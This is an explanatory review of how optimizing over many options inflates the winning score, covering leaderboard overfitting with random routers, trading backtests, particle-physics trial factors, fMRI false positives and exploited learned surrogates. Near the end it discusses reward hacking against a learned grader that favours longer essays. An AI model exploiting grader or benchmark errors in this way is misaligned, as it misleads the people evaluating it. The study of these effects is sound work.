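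In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked a leaderboard by searching among many similar systems. They took two language models with different strengths and created up to 32,768 routers, each of which randomly assigns every prompt to one of the two models. They received leaderboard feedback on some of these routers, kept the successful ones, and combined them into a final router by majority vote.

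The final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5 percent of trials, averaged over four benchmarks, when the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. The rate was 95.2 percent when the leaderboard showed the task scores of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks. The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions.

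These routers are very similar by Mania and colleagues' measure. If the two underlying models score differently on 20 percent of prompts, any two random routers receive the same score on about 90 percent. But the routers' choices are independent on the prompts where the models score differently, and the majority vote combines the lucky ones into one new router. Correlation limits the largest error among the options already tried, but an adaptive search can use their scores to build an option with a much larger error. Allouah and Duchi list model similarity as one possible reason ordinary development might remain reliable with detailed feedback, but nobody has yet established whether it does.

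### The largest possible optimism

The equal-correlation formula assumes Gaussian errors. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) instead bounds the expected largest error when only the total variance and the type of dependence are known. If the errors average zero, this expectation is at most a constant times √T, where T is the sum of their N variances. The constants in the table are sharp, meaning that some distribution of errors reaches each of them. Viakhirev and colleagues proved the second and third, and earlier authors proved the other two. Computer-checked proofs cover all the theorems in the paper.

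| Dependence between errors | Constant | Largest expected error for N = 10, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | √((N − 1)/N) | 3.00 |
| No negative correlations | (N − 1)/N | 2.85 |
| Independent | √((N − 1)/(2N)) | 2.12 |
| Independent and identically distributed | (N − 1)/√(N(2N − 1)) | 2.06 |

For comparison, ten independent Gaussian errors with variance 1 give 1.54, and ten Gaussian errors with a correlation of 0.5 give 1.09.

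The limit is higher for errors with no negative correlations than for independent ones because errors can have zero correlation and still depend on one another. Suppose that, in every contest, one of ten options chosen at random has an error of +9 and the other nine have errors of −1. The covariance between any two errors is −1. Suppose also that the same random amount, with mean zero and variance 1, is then added to all ten errors. The added amount cancels the negative covariance, so the errors are uncorrelated. Each has a variance of 10, and the largest of them averages 9.

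This arrangement is so harmful because every contest has exactly one lucky option. If each option independently had a one in ten chance of being lucky, 35 percent of contests would have no lucky option and 26 percent would have two or more, of which only one could win. For this total variance, the expected largest error can't exceed 6.7 if the errors are independent, whatever their distribution.

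Real test scores rarely match the worst case. Their correlation comes mostly from questions that are easy or hard for every candidate. This shared variation increases the total variance, and therefore the limit, but it cancels when the candidates are compared.

### Shared questions and separate questions

Viakhirev and colleagues studied 448 selection settings. In half of them, all candidates answered the same questions, while in the other half the researchers divided the question budget so that each candidate answered its own random sample. Some settings compared eight configurations of the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on four benchmarks. The configurations differed in whether the model saw worked examples, whether it reasoned step by step, and how random its output was. The other settings compared small classifiers.

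The largest error averaged 75 percent of its theoretical limit in the median setting with separate questions, but only 37 percent with shared questions. Sharing questions also reduced optimism in all 220 comparisons where both results were precise enough, by a median factor of 4.85.

One case used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with a budget of 64 questions. When all eight configurations answered the same 64, the winner's score was 3.09 percentage points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each configuration had its own eight questions, the figure was 18.87 points. (Viakhirev and colleagues define optimism relative to the best available option, so their figures leave out the part that equals regret.)

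Correlation explains only part of this sixfold difference, because the shared design also gives each configuration eight times as many questions. That alone reduces the standard deviation of each score by a factor of √8, or 2.83. The expected largest error fell by a factor of 4.67, from 24.07 to 5.15 points. The remaining factor of 1.65 is roughly the effect of correlation. If every pair of configurations is equally correlated, this factor implies ρ of about 0.63, close to the value for image classifiers. Optimism fell by even more than the largest error because real differences between the configurations matter more when the errors are small.

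The effect on regret was less consistent. On MMLU-Pro, regret was 0.44 points with shared questions and 2.54 with separate ones. But in six of the nine candidate populations tested with eight candidates and 64 questions, regret was higher with shared questions, by at most 0.37 points.

The experiments also show that Gaussian calculations can overestimate optimism when highly accurate classifiers are tested on few questions. For three groups of classifiers that were all more than 95 percent accurate, a Gaussian model with the correct covariances predicted optimism of 7.6 to 7.9 points with eight questions per candidate. The actual optimism was 2.1 to 2.4 points, because no score can exceed 100 percent. The Gaussian predictions were much better with more questions per candidate.

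### The best of many trading strategies

Investors backtest a trading strategy by running it on past prices. A common score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. If an investor backtests 100 worthless, uncorrelated strategies on ten years of daily data, the highest annual Sharpe ratio will be about 0.8 on average.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced the deflated Sharpe ratio in 2014 to correct for this. As Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, it adjusts the threshold for significance to the number of trials and to the skewness and kurtosis of the returns, which measure their asymmetry and the weight of their tails. The first step is to calculate the Sharpe ratio that luck alone would produce,

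SR₀ = s × m_N,

where s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the N trials and m_N is again the expected largest of N independent standard normal draws. The second step compares the winner's Sharpe ratio, SR, with this benchmark:

z = (SR − SR₀) × √(D − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1) × SR² / 4).

D is the number of returns, g₃ is their skewness, and g₄ is their kurtosis. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so a value near 1 is evidence that the strategy beats the luck benchmark.

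Pav (2019), in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, points out that the benchmark assumes uncorrelated strategies. How much this matters depends on the pattern of correlation. If every pair of trials has the same correlation ρ, their shared error doesn't spread the trials apart, so s already includes the factor √(1 − ρ). Reducing N as well would correct for the same correlation twice. But if 1,000 trials consist of ten groups of exact copies, s falls by only about 5 percent. Unless the analyst also reduces N from 1,000 to ten, the benchmark would be about 3.1 standard errors, twice the correct value of 1.54.

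Pav's own method, which doesn't require choosing an effective number, calculates how the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio would be distributed given that the strategy came first. It needs only the winner's correlations with the other strategies. In simulations, it kept false positives at the intended rate but had little power to detect real skill when all the strategies were about equally good.

Nikolopoulos replaces the number of strategies with the participation ratio. In simulations, the best of 1,000 independent worthless strategies had an average absolute test statistic of 3.48 on the data used to select it and 0.80 on later data, which is what a single worthless strategy would produce.

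The correction was less accurate when strategies within a group were similar but not identical. For 500 strategies in ten groups with a correlation of 0.8 inside each group, it predicted a winning statistic of 2.12, while the simulated average was 2.81. Nikolopoulos also simulated a realistic search over 400 settings of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The participation ratio was only 2.9, but the winner averaged 2.56, slightly more than the best of 50 independent strategies. A search over 400 trend-following rules had a higher participation ratio, 5.9, but a lower winning statistic, 2.19, so the ratio put the two searches in the wrong order.

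Part of the explanation is that predictions and trades can have very different correlations. In another simulation, 1,000 sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with one another. The winning statistic averaged 1.82 when strategies traded on every prediction in proportion to its size, and 2.63 when they traded only on predictions more than two units from zero. Two models' predictions can be similar but often cross such a threshold on different days, so their trades overlap much less than their predictions do. As with the Qwen models, the useful correlation is between errors in the final score, which can be much lower than the correlation between the outputs used to produce that score.

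## Correlation length and dimension in continuous spaces

Many searches adjust continuous quantities, such as the dose of a drug or the level at which a trading strategy buys, so they have infinitely many options. The largest error would have no limit if the options' errors were independent and Gaussian, but it does have a limit when the errors are smooth, because neighbouring options have nearly the same error. If a map of the 100-kilometre coast listed a forecast every metre instead of every hundred metres, it would contain 100,000 forecasts instead of 1,000. But each new forecast would nearly repeat its neighbours, so the largest error would hardly change.

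### Counting correlation lengths

Suppose that a design has d adjustable quantities, each with a range of length L. The errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and their covariance is exp(−r²/2ℓ²) at distance r, as on the coast. Now divide the region into cells with sides of length ℓ. Errors within a cell are similar and errors in distant cells are almost independent, so the effective number of options is of order

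(L/ℓ)^d.

Putting this number into √(2 ln N) gives a largest error of roughly

√(2d ln(L/ℓ)).

| Dimensions d | Effective number, L/ℓ = 10 | Largest error | Effective number, L/ℓ = 5 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.1 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.0 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 4.8 | 3,125 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10^20 | 9.6 | about 10^14 | 8.0 |

Doubling the correlation length in twenty dimensions divides the effective number of independent options by 2^20, or about a million. But the largest error only falls from 9.6 to 8.0, because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of that number. Holding fifteen of the twenty quantities fixed instead would halve the largest error to 4.8.

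These leading-order figures are accurate only when L/ℓ is extremely large for a given dimension, and they are rough at L/ℓ = 10. The more exact methods described below give an expected largest error of at most 1.71 in one dimension and about 12.2 in twenty. Doubling the correlation length lowers the twenty-dimensional figure to about 10.8, so smoothness still helps only modestly.

These numbers are for the largest error anywhere in the region, which a limited search may never find. Random points in the twenty-dimensional region are so far apart that their errors are practically independent. If a search scored 1,000 of them, the largest error among them would average 3.24, the same as for any 1,000 independent options.

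### Upcrossings in one dimension

The engineer Stephen Rice worked out in the 1940s how often a random signal rises through a given level. The map's error along the coast can be treated as such a signal. It exceeds a level u somewhere only if it starts above u or crosses u from below. The chance that the largest error exceeds u is therefore at most the chance that the error starts above u plus the expected number of upward crossings of u.

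Rice's formula multiplies the probability density of the error at u by the average upward slope. For the covariance function above, the slope is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/ℓ and is independent of the error at the same point. The expected number of upcrossings is

L / (2πℓ) × e^(−u²/2).

This formula doesn't depend on the number of forecasts on the map. On the coast, L/ℓ is 5, so the chance of an error above three standard deviations is at most 1.0 percent, however closely the forecasts are spaced. For 1,000 independent forecasts, the chance would be 74 percent.

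Dividing the bound by the chance for a single beach gives another effective number of options, about 7.5 at three standard deviations and 11 at five. In a continuous space, this number keeps growing as the level rises, whereas with a finite list of options it approaches the length of the list.

Rice's formula requires the error to have a well-defined slope. If the covariance were exp(−r/ℓ) instead, the error would still be continuous, but so jagged that the expected number of upcrossings would be infinite.

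### The Euler characteristic in several dimensions

In two or more dimensions, the locations where the error exceeds u form patches. In two dimensions, the Euler characteristic of these patches is the number of separate patches minus the number of holes in them. Vitells and Gross (2011) explain in *Estimating the significance of a signal in a multi-dimensional search* that when u is high, there is usually no patch and occasionally one small patch without holes. The average Euler characteristic is therefore nearly equal to the chance that the largest error exceeds u.

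The average has a known formula at every level. For a region with sides of length L, the main term at high levels is

(L/ℓ)^d × u^(d−1) × e^(−u²/2) / (2π)^((d+1)/2).

In one dimension this is Rice's formula. In higher dimensions, the factor u^(d−1), which the simple cell count leaves out, can be enormous. It is the main reason the expected largest error in twenty dimensions is about 12.2 instead of the 9.6 given by the cell count. It would take roughly 10^33 independent options, not 10^20, to produce the same expected largest error.

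*Validity of the expected Euler characteristic heuristic* (Taylor, Takemura and Adler, 2005) proved that for smooth Gaussian errors, the approximation is off by an amount exponentially smaller than every term in the formula. *Excursion Probability of Certain Non-centered Smooth Gaussian Random Fields* (Cheng, 2015) extended the method to means that vary from place to place, as the mean score does when options differ in true value.

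Vitells and Gross applied the method to IceCube, a telescope at the South Pole that looks for sources of neutrinos in the sky. They simulated part of the sky with no sources, and one simulated map still contained a point more than four standard deviations above the background. To find out how unusual this was, they measured the average Euler characteristic at two low levels in only 20 simulations, which fixed the two unknown constants in the formula. The formula's predictions agreed with about 200,000 full simulations, especially for rare excesses. According to the fitted formula, roughly 18 percent of maps without any source contain an excess of four standard deviations, and 0.24 percent contain an excess of five standard deviations.

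### Covering numbers

Covering numbers also work for jagged errors, because they require only the distance between options from the Sudakov–Fernique inequality, √E(X_i − X_j)². The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that contain every option. The centre of a ball can represent all the options inside it, because their errors typically differ from the centre's by ε or less.

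Dudley's entropy integral, which the mathematician Richard Dudley published in 1967, uses these numbers to bound the expected largest error:

expected largest error ≤ C × ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε.

The integral runs over all radii from zero upwards, and C is a fixed constant. The proof connects one option to every other by a chain of steps between the centres of finer and finer coverings. At radius ε, there are at most about N(ε)² distinct steps, and each changes the error by an amount of order ε. The largest change is therefore of order ε√(ln N(ε)). When the radius halves, the steps halve too, while the logarithm usually grows only slowly, so the total stays finite even with infinitely many options.

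For the smooth covariance function, errors at points a short distance r apart differ by about r/ℓ. A ball of radius ε therefore extends a distance of about εℓ, and N(ε) is of order (L/(εℓ))^d. The bound is then of order √(d ln(L/ℓ)), which agrees with the cell count. For the jagged covariance exp(−r/ℓ), halving ε multiplies the covering number by about 4^d instead of 2^d, but the integral is still finite.

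Dudley's bound can be much too high when some parts of the space need finer coverings than others. Michel Talagrand's generic chaining is sharper because it varies the fineness from place to place, and its bound always matches the expected maximum of a Gaussian process up to a constant factor.

The largest error also stays close to its average. When each error has a standard deviation of 1, the Borell–TIS inequality implies that the chance of the largest error falling more than t below its average is at most e^(−t²/2). In the twenty-dimensional example, the largest error in the region therefore exceeds nine standard deviations in at least 98 percent of contests.

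### The look-elsewhere effect in particle physics

Physicists searching for a particle of unknown mass scan a range of masses for an excess of events above the background. Even if no particle exists, random fluctuations can produce a large excess somewhere in the range. This is called the look-elsewhere effect. Each mass is an option, and the strength of the excess there is its score, which is entirely error if there is no particle. The trial factor is the chance of an excess of at least a given strength anywhere in the range, divided by the chance of one at a single mass fixed in advance.

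Particle physicists conventionally claim a discovery only at five standard deviations. Directly estimating the chance of so large a fluctuation takes about ten million simulated experiments. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found a faster method based on a bound on upcrossings by the statistician Robert Davies. They count how often the score rises above a low level in about 100 simulations, then use a known formula to extrapolate to high levels. In their example, the score rose above the low level 4.34 times on average, which corresponds to 5.58 independent search regions. At high levels, the extrapolation closely matched the results of about a million simulations.

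For a large excess of Z standard deviations and R independent regions, the trial factor is approximately

1 + √(π/2) × R × Z.

With R = 5.58, the trial factor is 22 at three standard deviations and 36 at five. It is larger than the number of regions because the scan also picks the best mass within each region. Gross and Vitells show that this choice has the same effect as fitting one more parameter.

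Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, tested how much the number of options matters by scanning the same range at 100 masses and then at 350. The trial factor is the probability of a chance excess anywhere in the range divided by its probability at one mass. For an excess of about 3.2 standard deviations, it was 48 with 100 masses and 50 with 350. A Bonferroni correction would have used the number of masses as the factor, so 100 and 350.

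This result depends mostly on the width of the signal that the physicists look for. In the simulated scan, the range was 50 times as wide as the signal. A search for a wider signal averages over more of the data at each mass, so neighbouring scores are more alike and the trial factor is smaller. Two teams searching the same data for signals of different widths can therefore need different corrections. The correlation length depends on how the score is calculated as well as on the underlying noise, so a designer can sometimes change it by changing the calculation.

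When the ATLAS experiment announced the Higgs boson in 2012, its excess was 5.9 standard deviations at the best-fitting mass. Correcting for the search from 110 to 600 GeV (a unit physicists use for mass) reduced this to 5.1, which corresponds to a trial factor of about 100. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives trial factors of about 300 for a search for gamma-ray lines from galaxy clusters and about 1,000 for a search for features in the density variations of the early universe.

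A correction for one scan does not cover the other scans that physicists might have published. Grosso and colleagues trace the five-standard-deviation rule to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that physicists examined at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce several four-standard-deviation excesses a year, but a five-standard-deviation excess only about once every 35 years.

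### Resolution elements in brain imaging

Functional MRI records changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels. A typical study tests more than 100,000 voxels, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. Researchers usually smooth the images first, which makes neighbouring voxels more alike. In the 1990s, the statistician Keith Worsley and colleagues introduced a correction for multiple tests based on the expected Euler characteristic. The correction measures the brain's size in resolution elements, or resels, which are cubes whose sides equal the smoothness of the image. If the smoothness is 8 millimetres and each voxel is 2 millimetres wide, a resel contains 64 voxels, so 100,000 voxels make up about 1,600 resels.

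Treating resels as independent tests gives the wrong threshold. For a Gaussian image of this size, the main term of the Euler characteristic formula gives a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations for a 5 percent chance of any false positive. A Bonferroni correction for 100,000 voxels gives 4.89. Correcting for 1,600 independent tests, one per resel, gives only 4.00, and at that threshold the same formula predicts an average of 0.9 false peaks per image.

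In practice, tests of individual voxels have been too strict. Telschow and Davenport (2023), in *Precise FWER Control for Gaussian Related Fields*, attribute this mainly to the fact that the theory calculates how high the peaks of a continuous image are likely to be, while researchers check only the grid of voxels and can miss peaks that lie between them. The mismatch is worst when the image is not very smooth relative to the size of the voxels. To correct it, they treat the smoothed image as a continuous function and search for its true maximum.

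Tests based on the size of active regions had the opposite problem. They keep all voxels above a threshold, then check whether any connected cluster is larger than chance would produce. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tried them on brain scans of resting people, analyzed as if the people had been performing tasks. They ran 3 million group analyses with three popular software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. The analyses should have found a false effect 5 percent of the time. With a loose threshold of p = 0.01 for forming clusters, false positive rates reached 50 percent or more. With a threshold of p = 0.001, the rates were much lower but still usually above 5 percent.

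The main cause was the cluster tests' incorrect assumption that correlation falls with distance like the Gaussian-shaped covariance function used above. In an earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), Eklund and colleagues compared each brain map with shifted copies of itself and found that correlation extended much farther than this function implies. Long-range correlation makes large clusters more likely, but not high peaks, so the tests reported chance clusters as brain activity. The tests also wrongly assumed that smoothness is the same throughout the brain.

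News reports suggested that the problem had invalidated 40,000 studies, and the journal corrected two sentences that had encouraged this reading. Nichols estimated in *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016) that about 3,500 papers had used the most problematic threshold, and that another 13,000 had not corrected for multiple tests at all. Strong effects would probably survive a better analysis, even in the 3,500 papers.

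Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended the theory. They pointed out that tests of peak height worked acceptably, and that failure at a low threshold was to be expected because the cluster-size formulas are valid only at high ones. They also objected that giving every person the same pretend task could pick up real fluctuations shared across the scans. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, added that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample the images.

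Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) responded in *Cluster failure revisited* with new analyses, and found that varying the timing of the pretend tasks from person to person did not lower the false positive rates. They also recommended thorough testing on realistic data with no true effect. One alternative, the permutation test, repeatedly shuffles the group labels and reruns the analysis, so it doesn't assume a particular pattern of correlation. It gave false positive rates close to 5 percent when comparing two groups. When testing a single group, it sometimes failed until the researchers removed traces of breathing, heartbeat and other artifacts from the scans and used a two-sided test.

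Resting scans gave brain imaging researchers many examples of pure error, an advantage that most proxy optimization lacks. Without such data, researchers may have to guess the shape of the correlation. A correlation length estimated only from close neighbours is weak evidence about errors further apart.

### Distance between texts, programs and policies

The distance between two beaches or two voxels is obvious. For two texts, a simple measure is the number of word changes needed to turn one into the other. But inserting "not" into a medical answer can reverse its meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. A grader that looks mainly at style might give the original answer and its negation almost the same score. Since their true values differ greatly, the grader's errors on them would too, even though the texts are only one word apart.

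Programs have the same problem. Changing one character can stop a program from running, and two programs with no lines in common can give the same output for every input. A distance based on behaviour, such as the share of test inputs on which two programs differ, is often more informative. It resembles the measure of agreement that Mania and colleagues used for image classifiers. Small changes to the parameters of a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, can also have large or negligible effects on its behaviour. Researchers therefore often compare policies by the KL divergence between their action distributions, which measures how much one distribution differs from the other.

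None of these distances guarantees that nearby options have similar errors. The distance √E(X_i − X_j)² guarantees it by definition, but estimating that distance requires the true values of at least some options. An analyst could measure the errors of many pairs of answers and check whether the difference in error shrinks as the answers become more similar by some measure that is easier to compute. If it doesn't, that measure has no useful correlation length.

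Whatever distance measure is used, the number of coordinates can be much larger than the number that appreciably affect the proxy's error. Suppose a design has twenty measurements, but the error depends appreciably on only three of them. The effective number of options is then about 10^3 instead of 10^20, and the largest error is, to leading order, 3.7 instead of 9.6. More generally, each measurement i multiplies the effective number of options by about L_i/ℓ_i if its range L_i is longer than its correlation length ℓ_i, and by close to one if its range is much shorter.

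The options may also occupy only a small part of the space. Most sequences of letters are not sentences, and most combinations of pixels do not look like photographs. Intrinsic dimension measures how many directions of variation remain among the options that actually occur. Covering numbers provide one way to estimate it. If halving the radius of the balls multiplies the number needed to cover the set by eight, the set is three-dimensional at that scale, because 2³ = 8. The answer may change with the scale. A sheet of paper looks two-dimensional from far away but three-dimensional at scales smaller than its thickness.

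Learned scores complicate the calculation further because people usually don't choose their correlation length. Grosso and colleagues discuss this for machine-learning models that search for any unusual pattern in particle data. A more flexible model can respond to finer details, so there are more independent places where it can mistake noise for a signal. For most neural networks, this resolution depends on the architecture and training in ways that are hard to predict. One model they describe instead consists of only a few Gaussian bumps, so it can't distinguish more independent regions than it has bumps, even when the data have thousands of dimensions.

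A low intrinsic dimension limits the largest error only while the search stays among ordinary options. An optimizer that can change every letter or pixel may leave the set of ordinary sentences or photographs, and the relevant dimension can then be much closer to the nominal one. Errors outside that set may also differ in size and correlation from those measured inside it.

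## Whether the error or the true value varies faster

A search that compares similar options works better when the true value varies faster than the error from one option to the next. On the coast, the map's errors stay similar over about 20 kilometres. If the real temperature changes at every headland, neighbouring beaches differ much more in temperature than in error, and the map ranks them well. If the temperature hardly changes along the whole coast, most of the difference between two forecasts is error.

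### The difference between two nearby options

Suppose that the true value V and the error X are independent Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose values at any set of options are jointly Gaussian. Both have the squared-exponential covariance function used above, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X and correlation lengths ℓ_V and ℓ_X. For two options a distance r apart, the variance of the difference between their errors is

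2σ_X² × (1 − exp(−r²/2ℓ_X²)).

The same formula holds for true value, with σ_V and ℓ_V in place of σ_X and ℓ_X. When r is much smaller than ℓ_X, the variance is close to σ_X² × r²/ℓ_X², so the two errors typically differ by r × σ_X/ℓ_X. The typical slope of the error is therefore its standard deviation divided by its correlation length. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) gives the general rule for obtaining the variance of the slope from the second derivative of the covariance function.

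A slowly varying error nearly cancels when a search compares neighbours, and a rapidly varying one does not. A gradient search repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the score rises fastest. It mainly follows the error when

σ_X/ℓ_X > σ_V/ℓ_V.

The error can vary faster than the true value even if the proxy is very accurate. Let σ_V = 1, ℓ_V = 10, σ_X = 0.2 and ℓ_X = 0.5. The correlation between proxy and true value is 1/√1.04, or 0.98, but the typical slope of the error is 0.4, four times the true value's typical slope of 0.1.

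| Distance between options | Typical difference in true value | Typical difference in error | Chance that the higher-scoring option is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 90% |
| 30 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 94% |

True value accounts for 96 percent of the variance in scores among options picked at random, but only 6 percent of the variance in score differences between very close neighbours. These figures were calculated in a model, not measured on any real proxy.

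How well a proxy works can depend on the search method. A search that scored options throughout a wide range would do well here, because the errors are small compared with the differences in true value across that range. A search that climbs from a random starting point would gain little. In one dimension, Rice's formula applied to the slope gives an average of one peak every 1.9 units for the proxy and one every 36 units for the true value. The climb therefore usually ends within about one unit of its start, and the true value changes by only about 0.1 over that distance.

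With more dimensions, the proxy's gradient is more likely to point towards higher true value, because small contributions from many directions add up. In twenty dimensions, a very short step along the gradient raises the true value 86 percent of the time. But most of the step is still in directions that raise only the error, so it gains about a quarter as much true value as a step of the same length in the best direction.

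### Accurate models with misleading slopes

Physicists have run into this problem with density functional theory, which calculates the properties of atoms and molecules from their electron density. To find the stable state, a program searches for the density with the lowest energy. In *Finding Density Functionals with Machine Learning* (2011), Snyder, Rupp and colleagues trained a model on 100 examples to predict the kinetic energy of one particle in a one-dimensional box. The mean error was 0.15 kilocalories per mole, on energies that averaged 3,390. But the derivative of the predicted energy, which the search needs, oscillated wildly around the correct curve, and more training data did not help.

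*Understanding Machine-learned Density Functionals* (2014) traces the noise to directions with no data. The model represented each density by 500 numbers, but the training densities varied in only a few directions, so it had no information about how the energy changes in the others. Errors in hundreds of such directions add up to a large error in the gradient, and the search soon leaves the region where the model works.

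Snyder and colleagues got usable results by restricting the search to the five directions in which similar training densities varied most. The mean error at the densities the search found was still 3.0 kilocalories per mole, 20 times the error at the correct densities.

A more accurate model can be worse to search. In *Deep learning density functionals for gradient descent optimization*, Costa, Scriva and colleagues (2022) trained a standard neural network that explained 99.996 percent of the variance in energy, but gradient searches through it were unstable. Searches were stable through networks with additional averaging layers, although these explained only 99.96 to 99.97 percent, leaving eight to ten times as much variance unexplained. Costa and colleagues also note that a noisy derivative can lead a search to a predicted energy below the true minimum, which no real density can have. A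 learned model can avoid this instability; *Stable and Accurate Orbital-Free DFT Powered by Machine Learning* (2025) describes one for which the search converges on real molecules.

In *Learning While Searching*, Obeed and Jian (2026) directly measured whether a proxy's gradient points the right way. Their method searches for designs whose simulated response matches a target, with a neural network as a fast substitute for the simulator. They tested it on simulators with known gradients, so they could check whether the network's gradient pointed towards designs with a smaller true mismatch. When they corrected the network only at the latest design after each step, its gradient pointed the right way at 47 percent of the points they checked, no better than chance. When they also retrained the network regularly on all the data collected so far, this rose to 92 percent on one benchmark and 79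 percent on another. In a separate comparison on the same benchmarks, leaving out the retraining made the final median mismatch 442 times larger on the first and 2.1 times larger on the second. According to Obeed and Jian, correcting the network at a single design corrects its value there but not its gradient.

Independent errors are the extreme case, because their correlation length is effectively zero. If each run of a simulation has random noise with standard deviation σ, two runs differ by about √2 × σ even when the designs are almost identical. A slope estimated from those runs has an error of about √2 × σ/h, where h is the distance between the designs, so the error grows without limit as h shrinks. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) describes a model that learned values from averages of ten noisy runs but slopes from differences between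 runs, and gives this amplified noise as one reason its gradients were poor.

### Searches that exploit a learned surrogate

Engineers often replace a slow simulation with a surrogate, a fast model trained on past simulations. In offline design, they search the surrogate without running new simulations, so nothing corrects its errors during the search.

Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, measured how badly this can fail in a problem about fluid flowing through a porous material. The task is to find a map of permeability (how easily fluid passes through each point) that would produce a given map of pressure. They trained a neural network on 6,000 examples to predict pressure from permeability, then compared several search methods.

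| Search method | Relative error in pressure |
|---|---|
| Gradient search from a random map | 0.876 |
| Gradient search from a generative model's output | 0.134 |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 0.038 |
| Gradient search limited to maps a generative model can produce | 0.023 |

All four methods used the same type of surrogate, but the random-start gradient search had an error almost as large as the target itself. Yang and colleagues attribute this failure to adversarial designs, which lie outside the training data and match the target according to the surrogate but not in reality. Some of the failure may also come from searches that did not converge within the 100-step limit. The error depended heavily on the data, and was only 0.052 on a second dataset whose permeability maps contained just two values.

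A surrogate's error at the chosen design can be much larger than its average error. *ShapeBench* (2026) compares NeuralFoil, a neural network that predicts the lift and drag of wing sections, with the conventional simulator XFOIL. NeuralFoil's mean error in drag is as low as 0.37 percent in smooth flow and 2.0 percent after a stall. But the two programs' lift-to-drag ratios differed by about 9 percent at the design with the best ratio, and by up to 18 percent at some other designs that the search tried. These differences are not directly comparable with the drag errors, because taking a ratio amplifies errors. *ShapeBench* also attributes the gap to designs at the edge of the range where NeuralFoil is reliable.

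Another aerodynamic study, *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026), ran a search without a constraint to keep it where the surrogate has high confidence. The predicted cost of a short landing fell by 17 percent, from 192 to 160, but the surrogate's confidence dropped to nearly zero.

A gap between predicted and real performance can have causes other than exploitation. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) changed car shapes until a surrogate predicted 30 percent less drag. Flow simulations showed true reductions of about 14 to 21 percent, depending on the search method. Part of this gap exists because the surrogate predicts only the drag from air pressure and leaves out skin friction. That part would remain even if the surrogate predicted pressure drag perfectly.

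Good average accuracy doesn't guarantee successful optimization. In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) review a class of convex (bowl-shaped) functions with values between 0 and 1. A learner can predict these functions well on average from a moderate number of examples. But no algorithm can use such examples to guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum, because the examples contain almost no information about where the minimum is.

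Qian and colleagues prove that accurate gradients along the search's own path are sufficient for convex functions. Suppose that the true slope is at most G, the region has diameter D, and the surrogate's gradient is wrong by at most ζ at every point where the search uses it. After T steps of gradient descent with a suitable step size, the regret of the average visited point is at most

(G + ζ) × D/√T + ζ × D.

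The first term disappears as the search continues, but the second remains. The bound depends on the error's slope, not its size.

### Errors too broad for neighbours to reveal

The term ζ × D also shows that an error with a very gentle slope can greatly reduce true value over a long distance. Suppose that each sentence added to an essay lowers its true value by 0.01 points and raises the grader's error by 0.02 points, so the score rises by 0.01 points. Suppose also that two drafts one sentence apart typically differ in true value by 0.5 points for other reasons. The grader ranks about 98 percent of such pairs correctly, so an audit of neighbouring drafts would find almost nothing wrong. But longer essays still score slightly higher on average, and a search with enough comparisons will drift towards them. After 300 added sentences, this trend has raised the score by 3 points and lowered the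 true value by the same amount.

A Gaussian example shows the same reversal. The true value still has σ_V = 1 and ℓ_V = 10, but the error now has a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation length of 100. The error's slope is half that of the true value, so the higher-scoring of two close neighbours is better 85 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for two options very far apart. This proxy is a better guide for small steps than the one in the earlier example, even though its correlation with the true value is 0.20 rather than 0.98.

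An error that varies slowly across options does less harm if it is independent of the true value. It may determine which region the search ends up in, but it is nearly constant within that region, so the search can still find a good option there. The essay example is worse because the error increases in the same direction that the true value declines.

If the true value is known to be smooth, errors that vary over short distances are easier to detect than broad ones. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the true value changes by at most L per unit of distance, so two options a distance δ apart differ in true value by at most L × δ. If their scores differ by more than that, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them, even if nobody has measured the true value of either.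 This is part of the paper's case for training methods that avoid sharp peaks in the score, though the authors acknowledge that their theory does not show whether such training avoids flat regions where the proxy is wrong.

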